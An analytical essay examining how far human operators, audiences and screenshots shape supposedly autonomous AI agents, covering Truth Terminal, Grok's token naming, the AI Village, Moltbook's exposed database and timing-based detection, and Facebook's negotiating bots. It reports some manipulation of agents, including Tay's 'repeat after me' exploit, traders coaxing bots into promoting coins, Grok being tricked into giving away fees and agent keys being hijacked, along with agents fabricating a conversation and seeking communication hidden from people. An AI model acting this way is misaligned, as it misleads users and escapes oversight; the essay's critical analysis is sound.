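That claim also has less support than its repetition suggests. BeInCrypto wrote that the bot "generates content without human involvement", and IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* has almost the same sentence. One probably copied the other, or both copied a third page, so they count as one claim. Blockworks was inconsistent, calling the bot's endorsement of a token an "apparently independent choice" in another October newsletter.

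Ayrey therefore very probably reviewed everything the bot posted in July 2024, and he could block its posts until at least March 2025. These accounts contain no evidence that he wrote the posts himself.

### What choosing from many drafts does

Suppose that 5% of a model's drafts are striking and the operator reads 20 drafts before picking one to post. If p is the chance that any one draft is striking and n is the number of drafts, the chance of having at least one striking draft is:

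1 − (1 − p)^n

Each draft has a 95% chance of being dull, so all 20 will be dull about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The other 64% of the time, the operator has at least one striking draft to post. A follower who read 100 posts chosen this way would see about 64 striking ones, compared with about five without selection.

| Drafts read per post | Chance of a striking one if p = 5% | Chance of a striking one if p = 1% |
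|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |

The formula also applies to the Backrooms, where Pirate Wires counted 9,000 conversations. An idea with a 1 in 9,000 chance of appearing in any conversation has a 63% chance of appearing at least once across all 9,000. Finding one bizarre religion in the archive is therefore weak evidence about what the models usually discuss.

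The formula treats the drafts as independent, so it overstates how much choice the operator has. Twenty replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the later ones don't add much.

Selecting branches gives the operator more control than the formula implies. An operator who picks one of five continuations four times in a row reads only 20 snippets but follows one of 625 possible routes. Each choice also becomes part of the prompt for the next set of continuations, so choosing a gloomy opening makes a gloomy ending more likely.

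Selection can also affect the model itself. Ettinger reports that Ayrey monitored the bot to reinforce its learning. If the outputs he liked went back into its training, they would have made similar outputs more likely, and even an unfiltered sample of later drafts would partly reflect his taste.

Makers of simpler bots did something similar by hand. Exolymph describes how Courtney Stanton of the studio Feel Train repeatedly tested and edited a bot's source text, which Stanton compared to replaying the same level of a video game.

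Nobody can calculate how much selection shaped Truth Terminal's posts without knowing how many drafts Ayrey rejected. An operator who wants readers to judge an agent fairly could publish the rejected drafts, or at least say how many there were. Posting the first draft every time for a week would be even simpler.

### Marc Andreessen's bitcoin

On 8 July 2024, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared a post by Ayrey about what Truth Terminal would do with $5 million, adding "FREE @truth_terminal". The bot's account replied with its plan and later announced that the two were discussing whether Andreessen would buy and release the bot.

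Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead. The account replied with a list that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for tuning the model and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". It also asked for a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000, and Ayrey confirmed it had arrived, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

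The bot couldn't spend Marc Andreessen's $50,000, although the headline of Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* presents the money as a way for it to "Free Itself". JW reported in October that Ayrey still controlled the private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, and that the bot couldn't make transactions on its own. By then, somebody had moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets.

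Ayrey said within days of the negotiation that there was no unsupervised posting. He therefore almost certainly saw the bot's requests before Andreessen did, including the request for a stipend for Ayrey himself. He may not have suggested any of them, since a model trained on a person's chats about AI and money could easily produce such a list. Andreessen may also have known that a person was filtering the posts. Still, Ayrey's approval of these requests matters more than his approval of a joke would, because he stood to benefit.

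The Information describes Andreessen following the bot's account when it had only a few dozen followers, then chatting and joking with it and flattering it, so the bot did not need Ayrey's help to find him. Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were also trying to get its attention. Ayrey may still have favoured drafts that answered a billionaire.

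### Collaboration or performance

Ayrey's own descriptions give people a larger role than the headlines do. In October 2024, he called the project "a study in memetic contagion", meaning the spread of ideas from one mind to another. In a summary on X that IQ.wiki quotes, he described how two AIs produced an idea, his own paper carried it into a new model, and that model then persuaded a human.

He told Agnew in an interview that he wasn't sure what the agent was. It could be the model, which had persuaded him "through the sheer force of its humor" to act on its behalf, or the ideas, which strangers found so compelling that they made tokens about them. He thought the project didn't yet fit clearly into discussions of agents.

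The project is also partly a performance. Ayrey said in a podcast interview that he had decided to play a gullible AI researcher whom a model manipulates into doing its bidding. Pirate Wires describes him as "committed to the bit" of treating the bot as a sovereign entity. In January 2025, he set up a foundation through which the bot could enter into contracts with help from human custodians.

"Collaboration" seems the most accurate word, because Truth Terminal wrote things that Ayrey hadn't thought of and he decided which of them to pursue. Nous Research, which built an agent on sealed hardware to keep people out, calls the usual arrangement a "puppet show", but that term understates the model's contribution here.

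Calling it a performance is fair to followers who know that Ayrey is playing a part, but less fair to someone who buys a token believing that an independent AI endorsed it. Although Ayrey disclosed his filtering in a post on X months before the token existed, a buyer who arrived in October through a viral thread could easily have missed the post.

### When the audience does the prompting

An audience can influence an agent without the operator's help, and sometimes against the operator's wishes. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after "repeat after me", and they used this to make it post racist slogans. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack.

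Tay repeated some offensive lines because users instructed it to, but it also composed some itself. In a screenshot that leaves out the user's instruction, a repeated line looks the same as one Tay composed.

In July 2024, Truth Terminal's account proposed a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. According to Squiffs, users responded by "farming" interactions in the hope of qualifying. The bot may have produced the proposal without prompting, but thousands of people then had a financial reason to send it prompts.

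In October, the bot posted about a "new species" it called Goatseus Maximus, and an anonymous person turned the name into a memecoin, GOAT. Ayrey denied any part in creating the coin. Somebody tagged the bot in a post about GOAT, and traders who had bought the coin coaxed the bot into discussing it. The bot endorsed the coin, and its total value later passed $1 billion.

The Information reported that the bot promoted the coin "unprompted" by Ayrey. That may well be true, but the traders were prompting it constantly. The bot came up with the name, a stranger created the coin, and the bot endorsed it after people who stood to profit asked it to. If Ayrey was still approving posts, as Blockworks reported that month, he also approved the endorsement.

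The traders' posts soon dominated the model's output. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", and that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. This suggests that software was feeding other users' posts into the model's prompt without Ayrey choosing each one. Selecting among drafts does little to counter this kind of pressure, because if all 20 drafts promote a coin, the operator can only choose which promotion to publish, or publish nothing.

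One account got the bot to post about a token by threatening to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts. The filter protected the bot from traders but also gave Ayrey more influence over it, because he now decided which kinds of people could prompt it.

An operator could measure the audience's influence by generating two sets of drafts at the same moment, one with recent replies in the prompt and one without. If only the first set mentions a coin, the idea came from the audience.

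### The token that Grok named

On 7 March 2025, an X user called domin asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to suggest a name and ticker for a new token. The user wanted to give them to Bankrbot, a program that creates a token when somebody tags it on X with a name and ticker. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot and DRB, the crypto news site ForkLog reported. Within three days the token had a market value of $38 million, according to Bankless.

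Many people left domin out when they retold the story. In *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, mleejr wrote that Grok had "deployed its own token" with another AI agent. The token's page on OpenSea, a trading site, describes the launch as a "spontaneous" collaboration between AI agents, though the same sentence mentions a "casual Twitter prompt".

Accounts differ on who gave the final command. Bankless writes that the user deployed the token after getting the name from Grok, but The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that Grok's interactions with Bankrbot led to 17 tokens, and that Bankrbot's developers then stopped the bot from responding to Grok. BlockTempo quotes Bankrbot's developer as saying that trading fees went to Grok's wallet, as they would to a token's creator.

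Those details suggest that Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order. If so, two programs created a token without a person issuing the last command, but domin still chose the task, the tool and the moment. Grok only chose two names. Its reply began "For BankrBot deployment, suggest", so a careful reader could have guessed from that alone that somebody had asked for it.

Other users copied the method. On the same day, Grok gave "GrokCoin" as the name of its own memecoin after what ForkLog called a series of leading questions. A promotional release, Barchart's *Grok AI Independently Adopts Its Own Mascot*, claims that Grok "autonomously suggested" the name Grokster, although the same sentence begins "When prompted to propose".

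People could also prompt Grok to give money away. Bankrbot's developer wrote that somebody had tricked Grok into sending away its fees, though an observer who saw only the payment might have thought Grok was generous. Coinlive reported that the developer explained the decision to cut Grok off by saying that it "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet".

### Viewer chat in the AI Village

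Audience prompting can also be friendly. AI Digest runs a public experiment called the AI Village, which its founder, Adam Binksmith, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. *My pitch for the AI Village* describes the first season, in which four agents each had a computer and shared a group chat. They ran for hours every weekday. Their goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, and they raised about $2,000.

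The public could watch live and, during this period, write to the agents in the chat. A viewer could suggest a charity, explain how to get past a login page or distract everyone. The $2,000 is therefore a joint result of the agents and their audience. It also depends on who was watching, since people who spend an afternoon following AI agents are probably more willing than most to help them or donate.

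Influence through open chat is easier to trace than the other kinds because viewers' suggestions appear in the same record as the agents' replies. Readers can search the earlier messages to check whether an agent's idea came from a viewer. Outsiders can't do this with private drafts like Ayrey's.

The organisers later tried turning off the viewer chat, so that the agents would follow their own inclinations and have to manage without viewers' help. This better tests what the agents can do alone, though they could still contact people outside the project. Comparing seasons wouldn't show how much the chat had mattered, because the goals changed too. To measure that, the organisers would have to give two groups of identical agents the same goal and open the chat to only one group.

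## People posting as agents on Moltbook, and what posting times reveal

On Moltbook, people could write an agent's posts themselves instead of prompting it. Some researchers still accepted the site's claim to be for agents only. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop". Others tried to work out how many agents had people behind them, mainly from when the agents posted. Posting times show that much of the activity was automated, but they are a poor guide to how much of it people were directing.

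### The open database

Moltbook kept its accounts, posts and API keys in a database hosted by Supabase. Such a site can safely send every visitor a public database key as long as rules in the database limit what that key can read or change, but Moltbook hadn't set those rules. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers found the public key within minutes and could then read the private API keys of 1.5 million registered agents.

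Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently. 404 Media warned in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* that people could use it to make agents "post whatever they want". According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media confirmed that the agents' keys were accessible.

A person could therefore put words in an agent's mouth in several ways:

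- An owner could send a post with their own agent's key, using an ordinary web request and no language model.
- A stranger could do the same with a key copied from the database.
- A stranger could rewrite a published post without having the agent's key at all. Wiz did this to a live post, replacing its text with a note about the security test.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook had closed the last hole by 01:00. The fixes stopped strangers from copying keys or editing posts through the database, but owners could still post by hand with their own keys. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a post.

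The flaw also means that even an owner who never touched their agent can't be sure that a stranger didn't write or alter one of its posts before the fix. Wiz tested what the flaw let people do but didn't count how many had done it.

### How many owners there were

Wiz found about 17,000 owners in the database, an average of 88 registered agents each, and concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The average is misleading, because Moltbook didn't limit registrations and one person with a short script could add thousands of agents that never did anything. Luo and colleagues found that only 20,894 agents had posted by 2 February, when the site displayed a total of about 1.6 million. Li identified 18,651 owner accounts in a dataset with 55,932 posting agents, or about three per owner.

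Some owners probably ran many agents each. Among 22,020 agents from the first days, Li found that 31% shared a base name with at least two others, including 167 called "coalition_node". A shared name is weaker evidence of a shared owner when it is an obvious choice, such as "Gpt", which 125 agents had.

A person can also own many agents without writing their posts. A high ratio of agents to owners is, if anything, evidence of automation, because a person with 88 active agents would have much less time to type for each of them than a person with one.

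### Li's timing method

Li tried to separate automatic agents from human-prompted ones using only public data. The Network Contagion Research Institute had studied about 47,000 early posts and called the question of who wrote them "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thought posting times could resolve it, because human prompting would interrupt the regular posting produced by an agent's heartbeat.

He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

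CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. If an agent's gaps between posts are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours, but the CoV is about 1.3. Li left out comments because an agent may reply whenever another agent mentions it.

His data ran from the site's launch to 10 February. He classified only agents with at least five posts, which left 9,838:

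| CoV | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The idea is sensible, and Li published his code and data so others could check the work. But he had no set of agents known to be automatic or human-prompted, so he couldn't measure how often the labels were wrong. There are good reasons to think they were often wrong.

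### Automatic agents with irregular gaps

An agent doesn't necessarily post every time it checks Moltbook. If it posts at a random fraction q of its checks, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only when q is more than three-quarters. An agent that posts at a quarter of its checks has a CoV of about 0.87 and falls into the ambiguous group, even if its owner never intervenes.

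In addition, Moltbook's switch to checks every 30 minutes, on 5 February, came in the middle of Li's fortnight. Suppose an automatic agent posts every 4 hours for five days and then every 30 minutes for five days. It has 30 gaps of 4 hours and 240 gaps of half an hour:

- Average gap: (30 × 4 + 240 × 0.5) ÷ 270 = 0.89 hours
- Average squared gap: (30 × 16 + 240 × 0.25) ÷ 270 = 2.0
- Standard deviation: √(2.0 − 0.89²) = 1.10 hours
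- CoV: 1.10 ÷ 0.89 = 1.24

Li's method would label this agent human-influenced, although it followed its timer perfectly and the only change came from Moltbook's server.

An outage has a similar effect. Li says the site went offline for about two days, and the only gaps he describes removing are shorter than a second. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight, except during a 44-hour outage, would have a CoV of about 1.02.

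| Hypothetical account | CoV | Li's label |
|---|---:|---|
| Automatic, posts every 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Automatic, posts at a random quarter of its checks | 0.87 | Ambiguous |
| Automatic, every 4 hours for 14 days with a 44-hour outage | 1.02 | Human-influenced |
| Automatic, switches from 4 hours to 30 minutes halfway | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| A person typing one post a day between 8 and 9 a.m. | 0.02 | Autonomous |

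The last row shows the opposite mistake, where human prompting looks autonomous. Li acknowledges that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts, but someone who prompts their agent at breakfast every day would also do this unintentionally. CoV also doesn't detect advance instructions. An owner could fill SOUL.md with opinions to repeat, and the agent would still post them on a regular schedule.

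The labels are even less reliable for agents with few posts. An agent with five posts has only four gaps between them. If three gaps last 4 hours and the fourth lasts 28 because the owner's laptop was off for a day, the CoV is above 1.

Li's results suggest that the labels depend heavily on how long he watched. When he extended the study from ten days to fourteen, the share of agents labelled autonomous fell by 4.7 percentage points, because some agents' posting times no longer looked regular. In short windows after the restart, the share was between 39% and 48%, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Some agents may really have changed, but a longer period also gives outages, new settings and flat batteries more time to disrupt regular posting.

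The "autonomous" agents don't fit the four-hour theory very well either. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent with a four-hour heartbeat that posts once per check would post at most six times. Many of them were evidently on some other schedule.

A better timing test would check whether the gaps between an account's posts are close to multiples of a fixed interval, which would work even if the agent skipped some posts. An agent that checks Moltbook every four hours but often stays silent should leave gaps of about 4, 8 or 12 hours, while a person's gaps usually won't fit this pattern. The test would still need to allow for the change on 5 February.

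### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate his labels. After the breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had a CoV above 1.0, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the people who had been prompting their agents came back first, while automatic agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage.

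But the reset made every agent's owner log in again, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention that day, not that they were prompting the posts. An attentive owner could reconnect the agent in five minutes and then leave it alone for a week.

Part of the difference probably also comes from how CoV was calculated. For an agent that posted both before and after the shutdown, the outage counts as a gap between posts, which raises its CoV. Agents that joined later or never came back don't have that gap. If the early returners were mostly established agents, they would look more irregular than average even if nobody had prompted any of them. Li could have avoided this by calculating CoV only from posts made before the shutdown.

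The 36.9% is also the wrong comparison, since Li's figure for all classified agents is 54.8%. Using that figure reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large. More worryingly, Li gives two incompatible accounts of which agents came back first. In one passage, he says the human-operated agents did. In another, he explains a rise in the autonomous share from 3 to 6 February by saying that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did.

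Li's dates for the outage also don't match the length he gives for it. In the methods section of his 12 February version, he puts the outage between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February. That is almost 68 hours, but he uses 44 throughout. Starting a day later, on 1 February, would give 44 hours, and his introduction mentions that date.

It isn't clear that the site was fully offline for either period. Li himself counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues show a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, Luo and colleagues downloaded posts from the site on 2 February, and Wiz's hour-by-hour timeline of the repairs includes no shutdown. Perhaps only part of the service was down. In any case, the outage lacks the clear before and after that a natural experiment needs.

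#### Signals that don't agree

Li also compared the timing labels with two other signs of human involvement. One was the content of the posts, such as promotional language or phrases suggesting that the agent had just completed an assigned task. The other was the owner's X account, since 31% of owners had no followers and might have created the account just for Moltbook. He expected both to correlate with human influence, but neither was related to CoV, with an association of 0.04 in each case on a scale from 0 to 1.

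Li interprets the lack of agreement between the three measures as evidence that they capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, because an owner could have an agent advertise a token at perfectly regular intervals. But the measures would also have disagreed if CoV didn't measure human involvement at all, so the result leaves the method without the support that agreement would have given.

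The labels can be misleading. Li found 118 copies of a message beginning "Karma for Karma", all from agents with very irregular timing, and counted them all as human-influenced. A person probably did start the spam, but the irregular timing more likely came from a script running in bursts than from somebody typing, since posting the same message 118 times is much easier with a program than by hand.

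Li discloses that he went from collecting data to a finished manuscript in under three weeks and relied extensively on AI tools, and he warns that errors might remain. His claim that Moltbook's viral themes mostly began with people depends partly on the same labels, so it needs other evidence.

### Bursts too fast for a person

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same statistic for the 100 most active agents still running in March and drew the opposite conclusion. They counted a CoV of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the 100 agents met that threshold. They took the irregularity as a sign of automation because the agents acted in rapid bursts and then went quiet. About 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type.

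This doesn't directly refute Li, since Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and used a lower cut-off. Comments can easily make an automatic agent's timing irregular. If an agent wakes every 30 minutes and leaves three comments 20 seconds apart, its gaps are 20 seconds, 20 seconds and just over 29 minutes, giving a CoV of about 1.37. Still, their result shows that irregular timing is not in itself a sign of human involvement. The shortest gaps are more informative, because a person can't post as fast as a program.

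#### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

Li's best evidence of human direction comes from the speed and coordination of posting rather than the coefficient of variation (CoV). Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, left 131,399 comments, or 32% of those he had collected up to 5 February. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps were posted on 5 February. EnronEnjoyer alone left 46,074 comments, about one every two seconds if it posted all day.

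The accounts also seemed to work together. On 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Such a short gap is hard to explain by chance, even though fast replies were common on Moltbook, because these accounts reached a post about 12 minutes after it appeared, on average. They mostly chose new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment would be prominent.

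Li first attributes all four accounts to a single human controller, but then reports that their comments varied more than those of typical accounts. He concedes that several operators may have been involved. One operator using a range of prompts could also explain the variety.

The 32% figure needs some care because Li had the text of only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments posted during the fortnight. The four accounts' known comments are about 3.4% of all 3.86 million. Their share of the comments he collected fell to 0.5% after 5 February. Other fast accounts then appeared, including one that left 6,705 comments, typically three seconds apart. Across his whole collection, 39% of comments had no author name, so nobody can attribute them to an account or a person.

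Somebody almost certainly decided to flood Moltbook with comments and set up the software to do it, but probably wrote very few of the comments, if any. A test for human typing would miss this, though it is one of the clearest cases of human direction on the site.

### Luo and colleagues' four warning signs

Luo and colleagues had a narrower reason to look for human-run accounts. They wanted to know whether owners who typed their agents' posts could explain why agents resembled their owners. They looked for four warning signs:

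- The account made fewer than 10% of its posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time.
- It went more than 12 hours without posting.
- Its number of posts varied unusually from hour to hour, putting it in the top 10% on that measure.
- It made more than 90% of its posts at weekends.

They treated an agent with at least three of these signs as possibly human-controlled. This flagged 942 agents, or 8.8% of their sample of 10,659. They also tried Li's cut-off, a CoV above 1.0, which flagged 2,142, or 20.1%.

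Both percentages are too low as estimates of human control, because the tests covered only the 4,197 agents with at least three posts. Among those, Luo and colleagues flagged 22% as apparently human-run with the four-sign test and 51%, more than twice as many, with the CoV test. The 51% is close to Li's 54.8%, but it hardly counts as independent confirmation, because both used the same measure on the same site in overlapping weeks.

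Requiring several signs is better than relying on one, because each has an innocent explanation. An agent running on a laptop that sleeps at night will seem to keep human hours. The data ran from Tuesday 27 January to Monday 2 February, so an agent that joined on the Saturday could easily have made nearly all its posts at the weekend. The test can also miss people, because midnight to 8 a.m. in New York is 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Berlin. Someone in Germany who posted during breakfast and lunch would appear to be active overnight.

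Luo and colleagues also argue that the site as a whole looked automated. Agents made 26.9% of their posts between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern Time, not far below the 33% expected if posting were even throughout the day. This is reasonable evidence of automation, but people spread across several continents could produce a similar pattern. The gaps between posts also clustered around 30 minutes, the default heartbeat. However, Moltbook nominally limited each agent to one post every 30 minutes, so a person posting as often as possible would have produced gaps of about the same length.

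The tests worked fairly well for Luo and colleagues' own purpose. Of the 37 features on which agents resembled their owners, 36 remained significant after they removed the agents with three or more warning signs, and 32 after they removed those with a high CoV. The resemblance therefore doesn't depend on the accounts that looked most human. But agents with only one or two posts, about 60% of the sample, stayed in it untested.

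### What share of Moltbook people directed

Even if all of Li's labels were correct, the true share of human-influenced agents could be anywhere from about 10% to 97%. Of the 55,932 agents that posted, he labeled 5,387 (9.6%) as human-influenced and 1,510 (2.7%) as autonomous. The rest were ambiguous or had posted too little to classify. Even the 10% isn't a reliable minimum, because automatic agents can easily score above 1.0 and be labeled human-influenced.

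Nobody has shown from posting times how many of Moltbook's ordinary posts a person wrote, requested or approved. Claims that over half of its agents were human-influenced, or that only 15% were autonomous, therefore go well beyond the data. The evidence also doesn't support describing Moltbook as a society without people, because owners could post by hand throughout, strangers could do so until the database was fixed, and somebody ran a large commenting operation.

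The share of agents that people directed also depends on what counts as direction. It includes nearly every agent on the site if choosing a persona file or installing Moltbook's skill is enough. If only writing the posts themselves counts, the share could be small, particularly among the busiest accounts. Posting times might help identify the cases in between, where an owner tells an agent to post now or suggests a topic, but someone would first have to test the method on agents whose history is known.

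Researchers could run that test fairly cheaply with 50 agents on Moltbook over two weeks. They could leave 25 alone, prompt the other 25 by hand at odd hours, and see how many CoV classifies correctly. Li recommends a controlled study of this kind. Moltbook could also help, because its server can record whether an agent fetched the checklist shortly before posting. A post without a recent fetch would be a reason to suspect that a person had prompted it, although a person could also fetch the page.

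## How screenshots and shares distort what the public sees

Most people who formed an opinion of Moltbook probably did so from screenshots. In *Dissecting the Internet's Most Novel Creature*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz wrote that 1 million people were watching the site in its first days. A single alarmed post about it on X had 20 million views, according to *Welcome to Moltbook*. One person can account for several views, but the gap is still large. An operator who picks among drafts is selecting what gets published. The audience and the press then select which posts to share, and this can mislead even if every post is genuine.

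A screenshot leaves out the persona file, the prompt and often the owner's name, along with the dull posts around the one it shows. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) cites a working paper by David Holtz of Columbia Business School, who found that more than 93% of Moltbook's comments got no reply and over a third of messages were exact copies of viral templates. People are unlikely to share repeated copies of the same template, so the public probably sees few of them.

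### The first week of coverage

On 30 January, two days after Moltbook opened, The Washington Times (2026) reported that "only the autonomous units themselves can post and reply", which was Moltbook's description of itself.

Many of the screenshots that spread over the weekend were about secrecy. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) collected several. One agent proposed a language that only agents could understand, another asked why agents communicated in English at all, and a third wanted private spaces away from people. A *New York Post* headline read "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". Moltbook's own X account also suggested on 1 February that the agents might "start communicating where you can't see", according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026).

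Elon Musk said the launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point when AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, called the agents' behaviour "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and gave their discussions of how to speak privately as an example.

After some criticism, Karpathy wrote that a lot of the activity was garbage, including spam, scams and posts that people had prompted or faked to earn a share of advertising revenue. He called the site a "dumpster fire". But he stood by his larger point that nobody had connected so many capable agents through one shared forum before, and wrote that he was "not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle". Huamani reported that Karpathy had backtracked, which is fair about the posts but leaves out his larger point.

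The site's count of 1.6 million agents was misleading too. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register 1 million of them.

### Tracing the viral posts

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. His employer warns the public about the dangers of advanced AI, so he had little reason to play the posts down.

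9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* quotes Stewart's findings in full but introduces them by saying he found the posts were fake. His evidence doesn't show that for two of the three posts. An owner who sells a messaging app for agents benefits when an agent asks for one, but this only establishes a motive. The owner might have typed the post, requested it, or discussed the product with an agent that later brought it up unprompted.

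The claim that a post "doesn't exist" also needs some care, because the post may have been deleted, and Moltbook was hard to search at the time. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists other popular posts that turned out to be fake. In one, an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. Another showed a test meant to keep humans out by requiring 10,000 clicks in under a second.

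The post that Karpathy shared, which complained that whenever agents coordinate, "we perform for a public audience", has several claimed authors. *MIT Technology Review* found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026). Peter Girnus says he wrote it in 20 minutes, a claim that Complex repeats without confirming. But an agent called eudaemon_0 had told Karpathy that it wrote what appears to be the same post. It named the encryption tool, ClaudeConnect, which would fit Stewart's marketing explanation. It also said that its owner could read all its encrypted messages and that the encryption was meant to keep out third parties. If so, the screenshot left out a fact that makes the post much less alarming.

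#### The "AI theater" critique

In *Moltbook was peak AI theater*, an *MIT Technology Review* article, Heaven (2026) argues that Moltbook revealed more about people's mania for AI than about the future of agents. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes the magazine's description of even the bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". The same passage quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a developer of agent systems for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

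Greyling's claim is too strong, because the heartbeat is meant to let an agent act without a new instruction. One owner reported that his agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never happened. If he is right, the post was false, but nobody directed it.

Engadget reported that a *Wired* reporter joined Moltbook posing as an agent and found it fairly easy with ChatGPT's help. Other users shared screenshots of themselves telling their agents what to post, according to The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* These examples show that people could fake or script posts, but not how many did.

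### Concentrated upvotes and rare themes

Upvotes on Moltbook went to very few posts. Li credits Tunguz with calculating a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes across nearly 100,000 posts. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when every post has the same number of upvotes to nearly 1 when a single post has them all. A site where 2.1% of posts split all the upvotes equally would have the same coefficient.

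Some of this inequality probably arose because the site was new. Daily posts grew from 42 to 36,905 in 72 hours, so many posts had little time to collect votes. WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t* (2026) also points out that people who ran many agents could have them push a topic.

The posts that alarmed people on X were different from the ones with the most upvotes on the site. When Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten looked, the top post described a competently handled coding task, and the second was a complaint in Chinese about how agents compress their memories. People outside the site evidently preferred different posts, and their preferences determined what the public saw.

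A rare theme can still supply plenty of screenshots. Li puts Moltbook's output on 31 January at nearly 43,000 posts. Suppose that 0.43% of them were about overthrowing humans. Somebody who read 100 posts at random would have a 65% chance of finding none, but the day's total would be:

43,000 × 0.0043 ≈ 185 posts

If each news article quoted three of these posts, one day's supply would be enough for about 60 articles with no repeats. Even if every quotation were accurate, readers would get a false impression of the site unless the articles also gave the 43,000 figure.

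What people see on X depends on how much more often users share the alarming posts. If p is the proportion of alarming posts on the site and users share them w times as often as other posts, their proportion among shared posts is:

wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

| How many times as often users share alarming posts | Alarming posts as a proportion of those shared |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.43% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 30% |
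| 1,000 | 81% |

Several alarming screenshots may also come from the same few accounts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) studied posts from April and May that made strong claims on behalf of AI agents as a group, for example about what "we agents" are owed. Only 26 of the 227 authors analysed made any such claim, and two of them made 44% of the claims. Someone who saw ten of these posts could easily conclude that agents in general were developing a group identity.

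The exact percentages are uncertain because a second AI model, checking a sample, confirmed only 38% of the claims the first had flagged. Cha and Kim also found that strong claims didn't bring posts extra comments, so such claims apparently had no special appeal on Moltbook itself.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

A similar panic occurred in 2017 over an experiment at Facebook. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to divide a handful of books, hats and balls in *Deal or No Deal?*. Each bot had private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised against another bot, and training reinforced whatever wording led to a good score.

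The bots were scored on the deal, not on their English, so if both kept changing, they could drift into any code that worked for the two of them. Lewis and colleagues mention this in a single sentence, explaining that they updated only one bot because changing both "led to divergence from human language". They also returned to the human dialogues after every four rounds of practice. Facebook reported in *Deal or no deal?* that most people who negotiated with the finished bots didn't realise they were talking to a machine.

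The paper came out in June. At the end of July, it resurfaced as a story about Facebook shutting down bots that had invented their own language. An Australian television channel called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The supposed language included lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Business Standard reported that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "shutting down AI". The Register also rejected the shutdown story but wrote that the researchers had fixed a software bug, whereas the paper describes a choice of training method.

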